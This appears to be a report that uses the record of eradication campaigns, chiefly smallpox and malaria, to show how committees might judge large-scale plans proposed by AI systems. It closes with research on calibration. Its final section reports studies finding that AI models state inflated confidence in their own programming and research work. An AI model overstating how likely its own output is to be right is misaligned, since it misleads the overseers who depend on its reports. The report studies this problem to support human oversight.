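# Judging large-scale plans from AI systems by the history of eradication campaigns

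## Eradication campaigns and the question they raise about AI plans

An eradication campaign is an organised attempt to reduce an infection to zero worldwide and keep it there. Foundations, governments and the World Health Organization (WHO) have mounted about eight since the early twentieth century. The campaigns against smallpox and rinderpest, a viral disease of cattle, reached their goal. Those against hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria did not, and those against polio and Guinea worm are still running after roughly forty years.

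Experts planned these campaigns, and their sponsors believed in them enough to pay for years of work. Their record is therefore useful for judging large-scale plans from AI systems, including plans outside medicine. Suppose an AI system proposes a plan to end a problem everywhere, such as a disease or a crop pest, and puts the chance of success at 95%. The plan is long and detailed, and nobody on the committee that has to vote on it can find an obvious mistake. What should the committee ask before it approves, changes or rejects the plan? In this report, an overseer is any person or body with that power. A sweeping intervention is a plan that would act on a whole population, continent or ecosystem at once, or nearly so, as eradication campaigns do.

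### Eradication, elimination and control

*Elimination and eradication goals for communicable diseases* (Khawar, Donovan and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard definitions of three possible goals for a public health campaign, which come from a 1997 workshop. Eradication is the permanent reduction of an infection to zero worldwide, so that control measures can end. Elimination is the reduction of an infection to zero in a defined area, where measures must continue because the infection can return from outside. Control means holding a disease at a tolerable level through measures with no end date.

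Controlling a disease costs a country money every year. Spending heavily on the last few cases makes sense only because eradication could end that expense.

In practice, people use these words loosely. Khawar and colleagues counted nine kinds of official goal across 27 infectious conditions, and six of the nine amounted to control under the 1997 definitions. One of those six is called "elimination as a public health problem", a goal that leprosy met in 2000. *Towards the endgame and beyond* (Klepac, Metcalf and colleagues, 2013) gives the threshold as fewer than one case per 10,000 people. The target date for interrupting leprosy's transmission is 2030. An overseer who reads "eliminate" in a plan can therefore start by asking where cases would fall to zero and who would keep paying afterwards.

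### The number a campaign has to beat

Whether a campaign can reach zero cases depends first on the basic reproduction number (R0), the average number of new infections that one case causes in a population where nobody is immune.

If a disease has an R0 of 5, each case infects five people on average when nobody is immune. A vaccine that fully protects a share *p* of the population protects the same share of those five, so the average falls to R0 × (1 − *p*). With 60% of people immune, each case still leads to two more, and the outbreak doubles with every round of infection. The average reaches 1 when *p* equals 1 − 1/R0, which is 80% for this disease. Above that level the infection dies out, even though some people remain unprotected. Eradication is possible because a campaign does not have to reach everybody.

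Raising coverage a few points further above the threshold can more than halve the time a disease takes to decline. At 85% coverage, each case produces 0.75 new ones, and 1,000 cases take about 24 rounds of infection to fall to one. At 90%, each case produces 0.5, and the same decline takes ten rounds.

All of this holds only if people mix evenly and coverage is the same everywhere, which is never the case. In a country with 90% coverage on average, a district at 50% has a reproduction number of 2.5, and the infection can persist there indefinitely. Bannu, a district in north-west Pakistan, has this problem with polio. Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 12th polio case of 2026* (2026) put four of the country's twelve cases there, and the national emergency centre said that poor security had kept children in the district from getting vaccinated. Protection also weakens as a campaign succeeds. Klepac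 and colleagues point out that when an infection becomes rare, people without immunity accumulate, so the reproduction number rises while the case count is still low. They cite large measles outbreaks in Mongolia in 2001 and Burkina Faso in 2009.

### Eight campaigns and where they stand

The table covers rinderpest and the seven human diseases that international campaigns set out to eradicate. Some of the dates are a matter of convention. Klepac and colleagues date the start of the hookworm campaign to 1907, while *20th Century Disease Eradication Programs & Their Legacies for Health Systems* (Whitacre, Agarwal and Moon, 2021) dates it to 1909, with the Rockefeller Sanitary Commission. The sources also differ by a few years on yaws, a bacterial infection that disfigures the skin and bones, mostly in children.

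| Target | Start | Main tool | Outcome | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hookworm | 1909 | Drug treatment, teaching about hygiene | Failure: treatment made infections lighter but did not cure them | Goal is now control, by 2030 |
| Yellow fever | 1915 | Mosquito control | Failure: monkeys carry the virus | Endemic in many countries; goal is to end epidemics |
| Yaws | 1952 | Penicillin injections | Failure: near disappearance, then a return | New eradication target of 2030 |
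| Malaria | 1955 | Spraying houses with DDT | Failure: programme ended in 1969 | 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024 |
| Smallpox | 1966 | Vaccination | Success: last natural case in 1977, WHO certificate in 1980 | Extinct in nature |
| Guinea worm | 1986 | Water filters, health education | Unfinished | 10 human cases and 684 animal infections in 2025 |
| Polio | 1988 | Oral vaccine | Unfinished | At least 54 wild cases in 2026 by 4 December |
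| Rinderpest | 1994 | Vaccination of cattle | Success: official declaration in 2011 | Extinct in nature |

The two unfinished campaigns show how long the last stretch can be. The Sentinel's *World Polio Day 2026* (2026) gave the WHO's count of wild polio as 48 cases by late October, 42 of them in Afghanistan and six in Pakistan. Pakistan's count has since doubled to twelve, which brings the total to at least 54. The two countries had 52 between them in the whole of 2025. Khawar and colleagues list 2026 as the target date for eradicating polio, so the year that was supposed to bring zero has already brought more cases than the year before. Afghan health authorities, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026), blame the mass return of refugees from Pakistan, where the virus also still circulates. All the same, wild polio is down 99.9% since 1988, and one of its three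 types has been gone since 1999. (These counts leave out the paralysis that strains descended from the oral vaccine cause.)

Guinea worm is a parasite that people swallow in pond water and that comes out through the skin a year later, up to a metre long. The Carter Center, the American charity that leads the campaign, has no vaccine or medicine to use against it. Carter Center's *10 Guinea Worm Cases Reported Last Year, Lowest on Record* (2026) reports ten human cases in 2025, down from an estimated 3.5 million in 1986. But the worm also infects dogs and cats, and eradication has to include them. Human cases fell by a third between 2024 and 2025, while animal infections rose from 664 (*Progress Toward Eradication of Dracunculiasis (Guinea Worm Disease)*) to 684, so the combined total rose slightly. Cameroon had 445 of the 2025 animal infections, but its count for the first four months of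 the year fell from 250 in 2025 to 88 in 2026 (Carter Center, 2026).

Malaria is the largest of the failures, but even its results have been mixed. The number of countries where the disease is endemic fell from 108 to 80 between 2000 and 2024, according to WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026), but worldwide cases have recently been rising slowly.

### What two successes in eight can support

A base rate is how often plans of a given kind have worked, leaving aside the details of the new plan. Two of these eight eradication campaigns worked, so the base rate is 25%. It is two in six if we count only the finished campaigns, and it will be four in eight if polio and Guinea worm are both eradicated.

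Eight campaigns is a very small sample. If they were independent trials with the same chance of success, the usual 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from about 3% to about 65%. That range is too wide to be much of a guide, but it does exclude the 95% chance of success that the imaginary AI system gave its plan.

And they were not draws from one urn. Smallpox had no animal host and showed itself on the patient's face, whereas yellow fever persists in forest monkeys that no health worker can line up for treatment. The campaigns also learned from one another. Klepac and colleagues describe the smallpox and rinderpest programmes as built on the experience of the earlier failures, which is some reason to expect later campaigns to do better than earlier ones. (Polio and Guinea worm, both later than smallpox, are some reason for doubt.)

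The success rate depends on which campaigns are counted. *Eradication of Yaws* counts seven programmes against human diseases, with smallpox the only success. Whitacre and colleagues include a campaign against the mosquito *Aedes aegypti* in the Americas from 1947 to 1970, which would make the record two successes in nine. Hookworm arguably does not belong on the list, because the Sanitary Commission worked in only ten or so American states, despite having "eradication" in its name.

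The base rate is also subject to a selection effect, because every campaign in the table had already persuaded experts and sponsors that it would work. An overseer is judging a plan that has not yet passed such a review. The table leaves out the proposals that reviewers rejected, which would probably have done worse.

A campaign can fail to eradicate a disease and still be worthwhile. The Carter Center estimates that the Guinea worm campaign has prevented more than 100 million cases, and that benefit will remain even if the worm survives in Cameroon's dogs for another century. An overseer might reasonably approve a plan that will probably miss its stated goal, if the partial result is worth the effort and resources and nothing irreversible happens along the way. But partial results are hard to value after the fact. Whitacre and colleagues warn that sponsors, leaders and supporters of the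 campaigns wrote most of the literature about them, and they report a worry that single-disease programmes drain staff and money from ordinary health services.

The causes of failure are probably more useful than the failure rate. The hookworm drugs did not cure the infection, and yellow fever had a reservoir, a host in which an infection persists and from which it can return. Health services stopped treating yaws too early. The mosquitoes that carry malaria became resistant to the insecticide. No single check would have caught all four problems, and a reviewer who had learned the lesson of one campaign could easily have approved the next.

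### Why the question now concerns AI

AI companies have revived the ambition to end diseases on a large scale. In September, Mion (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to help cure most diseases within five to ten years. Mion also reported that the company's model, Claude, had discovered a molecular machine that may be a new mechanism for editing genes.

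A forecast like this should be judged differently from a plan, though the two are easily confused. Amodei's statement is a company leader's prediction about a whole technology. It doesn't specify a district, dose or budget, so a health ministry would have nothing to approve or refuse. A plan from a model would specify what to release or inject, where, in what order and who would pay. People could check it line by line, and whoever signed it would be accountable for it. Neither doubts about the forecast nor enthusiasm for it should affect whether a plan is approved.

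Claude's discovery, a gene-editing mechanism, is a possible tool rather than a plan. The history of yaws shows that an effective tool isn't enough to eradicate a disease. Penicillin cures yaws, and doctors had it throughout the campaign. *Yaws* (Rinaldi, 2008) reports that mass treatment removed the disease from many of the places where it had been common. Then attention moved to other emergencies, and yaws came back. So even if AI delivers the cures on Amodei's schedule, getting an infection to zero and keeping it there would still take planning, and AI systems are obvious candidates to do it.

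The analogy between eradication campaigns and AI plans has an obvious weak point. Committees designed the campaigns, under the pressures that committees face and with the science of their day. An AI system may have read everything published about malaria, and it can compare a thousand variants of a plan in an afternoon, so it is unclear why the failures of a committee in 1955 should count against it.

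Some of the failures perhaps should not count against plans from AI systems. Whitacre and colleagues describe how the malaria programme sidelined experienced malariologists in favour of young trainees from its own centres. A system that had absorbed the malariologists' knowledge might have planned better. Greater intelligence seems less likely to have prevented other failures. Guinea worm in dogs has complicated the campaign against the disease only since 2012, a quarter of a century after the campaign began. Before then, a planner who had read every paper on the disease would have found little reason to budget for tethering dogs. The analogy with AI plans is strongest for these failures, because they came from the worm, the mosquito or the villagers, and these will respond to a spray or a vaccine in the same way whoever drew up the plan.

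## Why smallpox was eradicated and malaria was not

In May 1955 the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, considered proposals to eradicate smallpox and malaria. It rejected the smallpox proposal as unrealistic and approved the malaria proposal almost without dissent. Twenty-five years later the Assembly declared smallpox eradicated, while malaria had returned in countries that had nearly eliminated it. WHO's official history, Smallpox and its Eradication, in its chapter *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, judges malaria eradication to have been by far the more expensive and doubtful project.

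### The malaria programme, 1955 to 1969

The hope of eradicating malaria depended on one insecticide, DDT, which the US Army first used against the disease in the Second World War. Most of the mosquitoes that carry malaria rest on a nearby wall after biting someone. If the wall has DDT on it, the mosquito dies before it can pass the parasite on. Earlier sprays wore off within a week, but DDT stayed deadly for six months or more, so a team could protect a remote village with one or two visits a year. In the Venezuelan states that kept reliable records, malaria deaths fell from a median of 173 per 100,000 people in the early 1940s to 2 in 1949. When Greece ran short of DDT and stopped spraying for a time, malaria didn't return, which suggested that spraying could one day end everywhere.

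In 1951 some mosquitoes in Greece began to survive DDT, and supporters of eradication argued that the world should wipe out malaria quickly, while DDT, its best weapon, still worked. They added that a few years of heavy spending would cost less than paying for control forever.

Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso (2011), in *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)*, describe the objections that critics raised at the time. Much of the malarial world had poor communications and little or no public health service. Nobody understood what a campaign of this size would cost or knew how to deal with malaria in tropical Africa. People who keep catching malaria build up some immunity but lose it after a few years of protection, so a campaign that stopped halfway could leave them in more danger than before.

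Most of these objections turned out to be right. WHO in effect conceded the last one at the start by leaving sub-Saharan Africa out of the programme, though it continued to call the programme global.

In 1956 a WHO expert committee drew up the plan for eradicating malaria. In a preparatory phase, workers mapped and numbered every house. In the attack phase, which lasted three to five years, teams sprayed the inside walls of every building twice a year. Once cases fell below a fixed rate, routine spraying stopped, and health workers searched for the remaining patients and treated them. After three years without transmission, the country's ordinary health service took over. The planners expected a country to reach that point within six to ten years. They believed they had all the tools they needed and only had to administer the program. The national plans they approved differed little from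 one another.

International money went only to countries that accepted both the goal and the method. By 1958, 63 countries, home to about 65% of the people living in malarious areas, had signed up. That number is poor evidence of how many believed in the plan, because a health minister who doubted it had few other sources of help on that scale.

Spending on malaria eradication from all sources came to about $1.4 billion between 1957 and 1967, and the programme took more than a quarter of WHO's available funds. The United States provided over 85% of WHO's special account for malaria until 1963, when it stopped contributing. Nájera and colleagues say that this considerably reduced WHO's capacity to give countries technical help. The budget figures in Smallpox and its Eradication suggest a smaller effect, at least on total spending. The special account had always supplied less than 30% of the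 malaria money that WHO administered, and WHO filled the gap from its regular budget. Spending in 1964 was about $13.3 million, almost the same as the year before. The loss of American money left less for other health work, but it probably doesn't explain the malaria programme's problems in the field.

The totals looked good for a while, as the share of people in malarious areas who lived where routine spraying had already ended rose from about 26% in 1959 to 59% in 1966. Malaria disappeared permanently from many regions, but most of the progress came in countries with fast-growing economies or with mosquitoes that bred for only part of the year. When WHO's malaria committee reviewed 42 national programmes in the mid-1960s, it found satisfactory progress in only 12. In some places the disease returned after years of absence, most notoriously in Ceylon (now Sri Lanka).

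The Assembly asked for a review of the strategy in 1967. Two years later Marcolino Candau, WHO's Director-General, reported that the methods were laborious and often too expensive for poor countries, and that global eradication would not be possible for many years without simpler ones. The Assembly then accepted control as the aim wherever eradication did not yet seem feasible, but kept eradication as the ultimate goal. UNICEF and the American aid agency phased out their support between 1970 and 1973. Oil shortages raised the price of insecticide, and severe epidemics followed in the Indian subcontinent and Turkey.

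### The smallpox programme, 1959 to 1980

Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, won smallpox eradication a second hearing in 1958. He pointed out that the Soviet Union, despite its size, had stopped transmission through compulsory vaccination but still had to guard against imported cases. The World Health Assembly approved global eradication unanimously in 1959, then provided almost no money. WHO estimated that vaccinating everybody in the affected countries would cost about $98 million, but it spent 0.6% of its funds on the programme from 1960 to 1966. For several years its only full-time smallpox staff were one doctor and a secretary, while the malaria division at headquarters had 28 professionals. In 1963 WHO made an emergency appeal for vaccine, and 15 countries pledged some 15 million doses. By early 1965 it had accepted about 6.6 million, while India alone needed 50 million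 a year.

The plan was to vaccinate 80% of each population within four or five years. India's records showed coverage above 80%, but the country still had smallpox. A WHO expert committee concluded in 1964 that the target must therefore be 100%. Checks in India had already shown that many vaccinations failed, vaccinators often treated the same people twice, and some of the reports were false. These problems kept true immunity in India far below 80%, and raising the target did not fix them.

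Mass vaccination had reached more than 95% of people in Central Java, Indonesia, but the province still had more than 1,700 smallpox cases in 1969. Most estimates of smallpox's R0 lie between about 3.5 and 6, so if people mixed evenly, immunity in 71% to 83% of them should have ended transmission. The virus was presumably spreading among clusters of people whom the vaccinators had missed.

Smallpox still declined during the lean years, from being endemic in 59 countries and territories in 1959 to 31 at the beginning of 1967. Bhattacharya and Campani (2019) argue in *Re-assessing the Foundations* that these gains made the later campaign possible, and that histories centred on American experts have overlooked them. WHO also missed many of these gains at the time. China, for example, had stopped transmission around 1961, but it was not yet a WHO member and released its data only in 1978.

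In 1966 Candau asked the Assembly for a separate $2.4 million for smallpox. The budget containing it passed by two votes, the narrowest margin in WHO's history to that point. The money came to less than $60,000 for each country due to have a programme. Accounts of the campaign often start with this vote.

Donald Henderson, an American epidemiologist, and Isao Arita, a medical officer at WHO, helped to write the new plan. It kept mass vaccination and also called for clinics and hospitals to report suspected cases every week, so that teams could go to each outbreak, find out how the virus had got there and stop it.

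The second task proved more important. In December 1966 William Foege, an American doctor working in eastern Nigeria, faced an outbreak with too little vaccine to protect the whole area. He asked missionaries with radios to report where the cases were, his team vaccinated the people around those cases, and the outbreak ended. Finding cases and vaccinating the people around them, instead of vaccinating everyone, became known as surveillance-containment.

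A simple calculation shows why it could work where mass vaccination stalled. In the earlier example of a disease with an R0 of 5 and 60% of people immune, each case leads to two more. If teams reach each patient early enough to prevent 60% of the infections he or she would otherwise cause, each case leads to only 0.8 new cases on average, and the outbreak shrinks with almost no change in overall vaccination coverage. The teams had time to do this with smallpox because patients infected others only once they had the rash, and 10 to 14 days passed between one round of cases and the next.

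Zhdanov's 1958 report had already recommended a similar system from the English city of Leicester, built on prompt reporting, isolation and quarantine, but the Soviet draft resolution left it out. Even after the success in Nigeria, many health officials preferred mass vaccination, which they knew how to run. From 1971 searchers carried a card with a picture of a smallpox patient and asked villagers whether they had seen anyone with a rash like that. Smallpox and its Eradication records that searchers in Somalia and India also asked schoolchildren.

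The vaccine also had to be improved. When WHO began to test batches from the many laboratories that made it, fewer than 10% were acceptable. Experts wrote simple production manuals, consultants visited the weaker producers, and laboratories in the Netherlands and Canada checked the results. The acceptable share rose from 31% in 1967 to 76% in 1972 and 96% in 1976. Some of the people whom the campaign counted as vaccinated in the early years had therefore probably received ineffective vaccine. A forked needle, introduced in 1968, let each vial vaccinate four or five times as many people, and a villager could learn to use it in 15 minutes.

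The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, though a laboratory in Birmingham, England, caused another infection in 1978. After a two-year search, an international commission confirmed in December 1979 that the disease was gone, and the Assembly celebrated the following May. Foreign donors had paid about $98 million since 1967, and the affected countries about $200 million. Malaria eradication had cost roughly eight times as much by 1975.

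### Biology as the explanation

Smallpox was an easier target than malaria, which probably explains much of the difference between the two programmes' results. One dose of smallpox vaccine protected a person for years. Villagers could recognize the disease by sight, the virus had no animal host, and it spread slowly enough for a team on foot to catch up with it. Malaria had no vaccine, and many people carried the parasite without feeling ill. DDT protected a house rather than a person, and teams had to spray it again every few months. In parts of tropical Africa, estimates of malaria's R0 run into the hundreds, so a campaign that blocked 95% of infections there would still not have stopped transmission.

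The other campaigns fit this explanation fairly well.

| Target | Long-lasting vaccine | Cases easy to see | Animal reservoir | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Yes | Yes | None | Eradicated |
| Rinderpest | Yes | Mostly | Wild animals caught it but did not sustain it | Eradicated |
| Polio | Yes, after several doses | No, most infections cause no symptoms | None | Unfinished |
| Guinea worm | No | Yes | Dogs and cats | Unfinished |
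| Yaws | No | Partly, some infections are latent | None known at the time | Failed |
| Malaria | No | No | None of importance | Failed |
| Yellow fever | Not until the 1930s | No | Monkeys | Failed |
| Hookworm | No | No | None of importance | Failed |

Of the eight campaigns, only those against smallpox and rinderpest have a good entry in every column, and only those two succeeded. This match may overstate how much the features matter, because people drew up the list of helpful features after they knew which campaigns had worked, and it isn't hard to find a pattern with eight cases and three features.

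Comparing countries within the malaria programme is a better test, because WHO applied nearly the same plan in very different places. The plan did best where mosquitoes bred for only part of the year, as the biological explanation predicts. But those countries also tended to be richer and to have working health services already, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference was due to the mosquitoes.

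### Organization as the explanation

The people who ran the smallpox campaign credited much of its success to how they ran it. *Smallpox and its Eradication* names two beliefs behind the malaria programme that they had learned to reject. One was that, given an effective tool, the only problem was applying it correctly. The other was that the same procedures would work in every country.

The history's next chapter, *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967-1980*, describes what they did instead. WHO set principles and left the methods to each country. It deliberately called its field handbook a draft and encouraged staff to adapt it. The handbook listed more than 20 subjects for research, although senior WHO officials had objected that everyone already knew enough about smallpox. The freedom to change course mattered because the planners of 1966 had counted on the jet injector,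 a pedal-powered vaccination gun, for Africa and South America. It was hard to maintain, and most countries instead used the forked needle, which WHO brought into the programme only in 1968.

Smallpox allows a rough test of this explanation, because the campaign's management changed while the virus stayed the same. Countries reported about 61,000 cases in 1960 and just under 50,000 in 1964, so the early programme had made little visible difference to the total. Within eleven years of the new plan's launch, there were no cases. But WHO's smallpox budget rose about tenfold at the same time as the management changed, and the vaccine improved soon afterwards, so either could account for part of the result. The early figures are also unreliable, and the fall in the number of infected countries suggests that the old approach was working better than those figures show.

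Nájera and colleagues report that China cleared malaria from most of its territory using local health workers, who found and treated cases and introduced control measures where they were needed. This method departed from WHO's instructions.

Rigid organization has sometimes succeeded, though. In 1939 Fred Soper, an American who worked for the Rockefeller Foundation, took charge of a campaign against an African malaria mosquito that had invaded north-east Brazil. He had about 4,000 strictly supervised workers and, by choice, no malaria specialists. The mosquito was gone in less than two years. A fixed procedure worked because the mosquito presented few surprises. It had arrived recently, and in the dry season it could breed only in isolated pools, where Soper's men could find it.

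The organizational explanation also comes largely from people with a stake in it. Henderson and Arita helped write the official history. Bhattacharya and Campani consider the book selective and think it gives too much credit to headquarters and too little to national programmes. If they are right, the case for local adaptation is stronger, but it is less likely that anyone in Geneva designed that adaptation.

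One way to weigh the two explanations is to imagine each programme with the other's management. A flexible malaria programme would almost certainly have failed to eradicate the disease by 1980. Malaria still kills some 600,000 people a year, despite decades of research, better drugs, treated bed nets and vaccines. A rigid smallpox programme might have succeeded at greater cost, or it might have stalled with the disease still spreading, as in Central Java. Malaria probably survived because of its biology, but the outcome for smallpox was less settled, and the programme's organization affected it. *Smallpox and its Eradication* says that success was never certain, even in the last years.

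Even if biology fully explains how the two campaigns ended, it doesn't explain why the Assembly chose malaria in 1955. An overseer can still learn from that choice, because the facts that made smallpox the better target were already available: the vaccine was 150 years old, nobody knew of an animal host, and large parts of the world had got rid of the disease.

### What officials expected

Malaria was chosen partly because DDT was new, unlike the smallpox vaccine. Many leaders in international health had spent their early careers fighting mosquitoes, so malaria was familiar to them. Arguments for urgency also contributed to the choice.

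Expectations for smallpox were much lower. Henderson later recounted that Candau wanted an American to run the programme so that when it failed, as he was sure it would, the United States would take the blame instead of WHO. Arita remembered things differently. Bhattacharya and Campani note that in his memoir Candau defends the goal before WHO's Executive Board in 1966. Both men may be right, since the head of an organization can argue in public for a programme that he doubts in private. According to Smallpox and its Eradication, Candau did tell his regional directors of his doubts straight after the 1966 vote. That July the director for South-East Asia wrote that the countries of his region were unlikely to eradicate smallpox in the near future. (India had its last case in 1975, so he was arguably correct.)

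Low expectations nearly damaged the programme. In the same month, senior officials cut the headquarters travel budget from $6,400 to $2,400, enough for about three trips, and more than halved research funding. They restored the money after Henderson offered to withdraw from the job. If he had accepted the cuts and failed, the sceptics would have taken the failure as proof they were right.

Candau's doubts were reasonable, given the plan in front of him. His expert committee had told him that vaccinators must reach everybody, but he had worked in Brazil and knew that they could not do this in the Amazon. If the committee was right, eradication was impossible. The committee was wrong, because surveillance-containment made it unnecessary to vaccinate everyone, but nobody had yet shown this on a large scale.

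The history of the two programmes suggests that officials could learn very little from a general feeling of promise or hopelessness. The reasons behind the feeling were more useful, because someone could check them. For example, "We would have to vaccinate everybody" is a claim about how smallpox spreads, and an outbreak in one part of Nigeria was enough to cast doubt on it. Two programmes are too few to show that overseers should distrust whatever everyone likes, and smallpox eradication also won a unanimous vote in 1959.

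A committee reviewing an AI system's plan could apply this with very little effort. Before the discussion, each member writes down whether the plan seems likely to work, and why. Some reasons will concern the plan's subject, such as whether workers can find the pest once it becomes rare, and members can investigate these. They should give very little weight to other reasons, such as that the technology is exciting or that the plan resembles one they used to work on.

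### Whether the malaria programme was worth doing

The malaria programme missed its goal by a wide margin, but it may still have been a good use of the money. It permanently removed the disease from many regions and was the first global health programme that tried to reach everyone. It also saved a great many lives, though Nájera and colleagues give no total and any estimate depends heavily on assumptions.

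The number of people living in areas where routine spraying had ended grew by roughly half a billion between 1959 and 1966. If malaria deaths among them had fallen as much as in Venezuela, by 171 per 100,000 a year, about 850,000 lives would have been saved each year. This rough estimate is surely too high, because malaria had been less deadly in many of these places, and Nájera and colleagues say that most of the reduction came where control programmes already worked well. DDT was also cheap and popular, so much of the spraying would have happened anyway.

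If the programme deserves credit for only a tenth of that gain, it would still have saved 850,000 lives over ten years, at about $1,600 each in the money of the time. This estimate leaves out people in areas where spraying continued, many of whom also benefited, and those who died when malaria returned. The true number of lives saved could easily be several million, but even 850,000 would make the programme reasonable value for money.

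With the same money and attention, ordinary malaria control, which promised no end date, might have saved most of the same lives and kept research going. The malaria eradication programme also hindered the campaign against smallpox. UNICEF, having paid for malaria eradication, refused to support a second eradication programme. Malaria services visited every house in many countries, but most would not look for smallpox cases or vaccinate anyone. In Ethiopia, malaria staff blocked the smallpox programme until 1971. Smallpox and its Eradication attributes the smallpox campaign's slow start between 1959 and 1966 largely to WHO's preoccupation with malaria.

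That delay may have been the malaria programme's most harmful effect. Countries reported 96,571 smallpox cases for 1959, and WHO staff later concluded that only about 1% of cases were being reported. The true number would then have been close to ten million, with probably more than a million deaths. If full support in 1959 had ended smallpox even one year sooner, it would have saved as many lives as a decade of malaria eradication did by the low estimate. Full support might not have ended it sooner, because the forked needle and surveillance-containment came later, and the smallpox staff learned much about how to run a campaign by watching the malaria programme go wrong. But the Assembly could have compared the two programmes in 1955, when both proposals were on its agenda, and an overseer who considers a sweeping plan by itself will not make that comparison.

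## How far an AI system's confidence in its own plan can be trusted

The officials who backed malaria eradication in 1955 were confident, but nobody made them put a number on it. An AI system will give a number whenever someone asks, and the imaginary committee has been given a 95% chance of success. Whether that estimate is more useful than a feeling of confidence depends on how often the system has been right about similar questions.

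### Proofs, forecasts and plans

If an AI system writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a simple program can check it line by line at once. The program accepts or rejects the proof regardless of how confident the system was.

Checking an AI system's forecasts takes time. If a system gives a 70% chance that Pakistan will report more than 15 polio cases next year, the outcome will be known by the following January. After a few hundred such forecasts, the system has a track record.

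A plan to end a disease is much harder to judge, because its effects depend on what villagers, mosquitoes and finance ministers do once it starts. It may take twenty years to find out whether the plan worked. If the committee rejects it, nobody will learn whether 95% confidence was reasonable.

AI systems now solve important open problems in mathematics. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, gives this as one reason he dropped his doubts about AI forecasting. It is some evidence of general ability, and a system that can do it will probably make few arithmetic mistakes in a vaccination schedule. But much of this success depends on programs that check proofs. If one in a hundred of a system's attempted proofs is correct, the program rejects the other 99 and the public sees the correct one. A planning system with the same success rate would give the committee 99 bad plans for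 every good one, and the committee would have no program to sort them. Testing the malaria plan meant spraying houses in dozens of countries for more than a decade.

An AI system's skill in one field carries over unevenly to others, even when the work in both is easy to check. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that OpenAI's model set a record on the mathematics index of Epoch AI, a research group, but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by three points on the software index. That gap is small, but planning a campaign is much less like mathematics than programming is, so skill in mathematics may carry over to it less well.

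### What calibration means

An AI system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, if it gives 80% confidence to each of many claims, about 80% of them are correct.

Suppose a system makes 200 predictions and gives each a 90% chance of coming true. If the system is well calibrated, about 180 will. If only 140 do, it was right 70% of the time and overconfident by 20 percentage points.

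Forecasters often measure the accuracy of stated probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where an outcome counts as 1 if the prediction came true and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a system gives every prediction a 90% probability and 70% of them come true, each true prediction scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and each false one scores 0.9² = 0.81, for an average of 0.25. The system could have got the same score by answering 50% every time, which requires no knowledge of the subject. If it had said 70% every time, it would have scored 0.21.

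Besides being well calibrated, a useful adviser gives higher probabilities to the plans that will succeed than to those that will fail, an ability researchers call discrimination. Someone who gave each of the eight eradication campaigns a 25% chance would have been perfectly calibrated, since two of them worked, but would not have helped the World Health Assembly choose between smallpox and malaria.

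Testing an AI system's claim that its plan is 95% likely to work requires many outcomes. If the system's first ten large-scale plans all worked, its true success rate could still be as low as 74% by the usual statistical standard. Showing that the rate was above 95% would take 59 successes in a row. There have been only about eight eradication campaigns in over a century, so the committee has to rely on evidence from shorter tasks.

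### AI forecasters have caught up with professionals

The evidence on short-term forecasting is very good. Metaculus, a forecasting website, puts the same questions to AI bots and professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points a year earlier. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 94% of the time, so this was a tie. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

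A second comparison had a similar result. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July, found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on an extrapolation. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that forecasters can only be ranked against each other, because a 100% hit rate means nothing if the questions are about whether the sun will rise.

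Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and entrants receive the market's current price. The pseudonymous writer Dominus calculated in August, in *The Copier Line* (2026), that none of the 527 entrants had clearly beaten that price and 442 had done worse. The superforecasters hadn't clearly beaten it either, so the result is no reason to prefer human forecasters. It does suggest that good forecasts on these questions depend partly on the crowd that set the price. Anyone judging a plan that an AI system has just written has no market price to start from.

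### Confidence in longer and more open-ended work

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, most of them now old, and found that they were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as psychologists had already found in people. This happened because the models' confidence changed less than their accuracy did. In one test, the models guessed the age at which someone would die and gave the probability that the guess was close. On average, they gave a 34% chance that the guess was within a year, while the true chance, based on official life tables, was about 10%.

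Newer models show the same problem on longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three leading models of the time attempt 100 difficult programming tasks, then asked the same models to review each solution and estimate the chance that it was right. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited AI agents that look up evidence before answering.

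| Task | System | Average stated confidence | Correct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed test questions | Eleven older models | 88% | 79% | Michael and colleagues |
| Guessing a lifespan to within a year | The same eleven | 34% | 10% | Michael and colleagues |
| Looking up evidence and answering | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 82% | *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* |
| Programming | GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | Kaddour and colleagues |
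| Programming | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | Kaddour and colleagues |
| Programming | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | Kaddour and colleagues |

Claude Fable 5 was an exception in the audit, close to calibrated and only mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. Models also differ a lot in how well they predict their own success before they start. *Blind Spots* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 to 15 points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 to 41. An overseer therefore needs the calibration record of the particular system that wrote the plan, and a record from quizzes is not enough.

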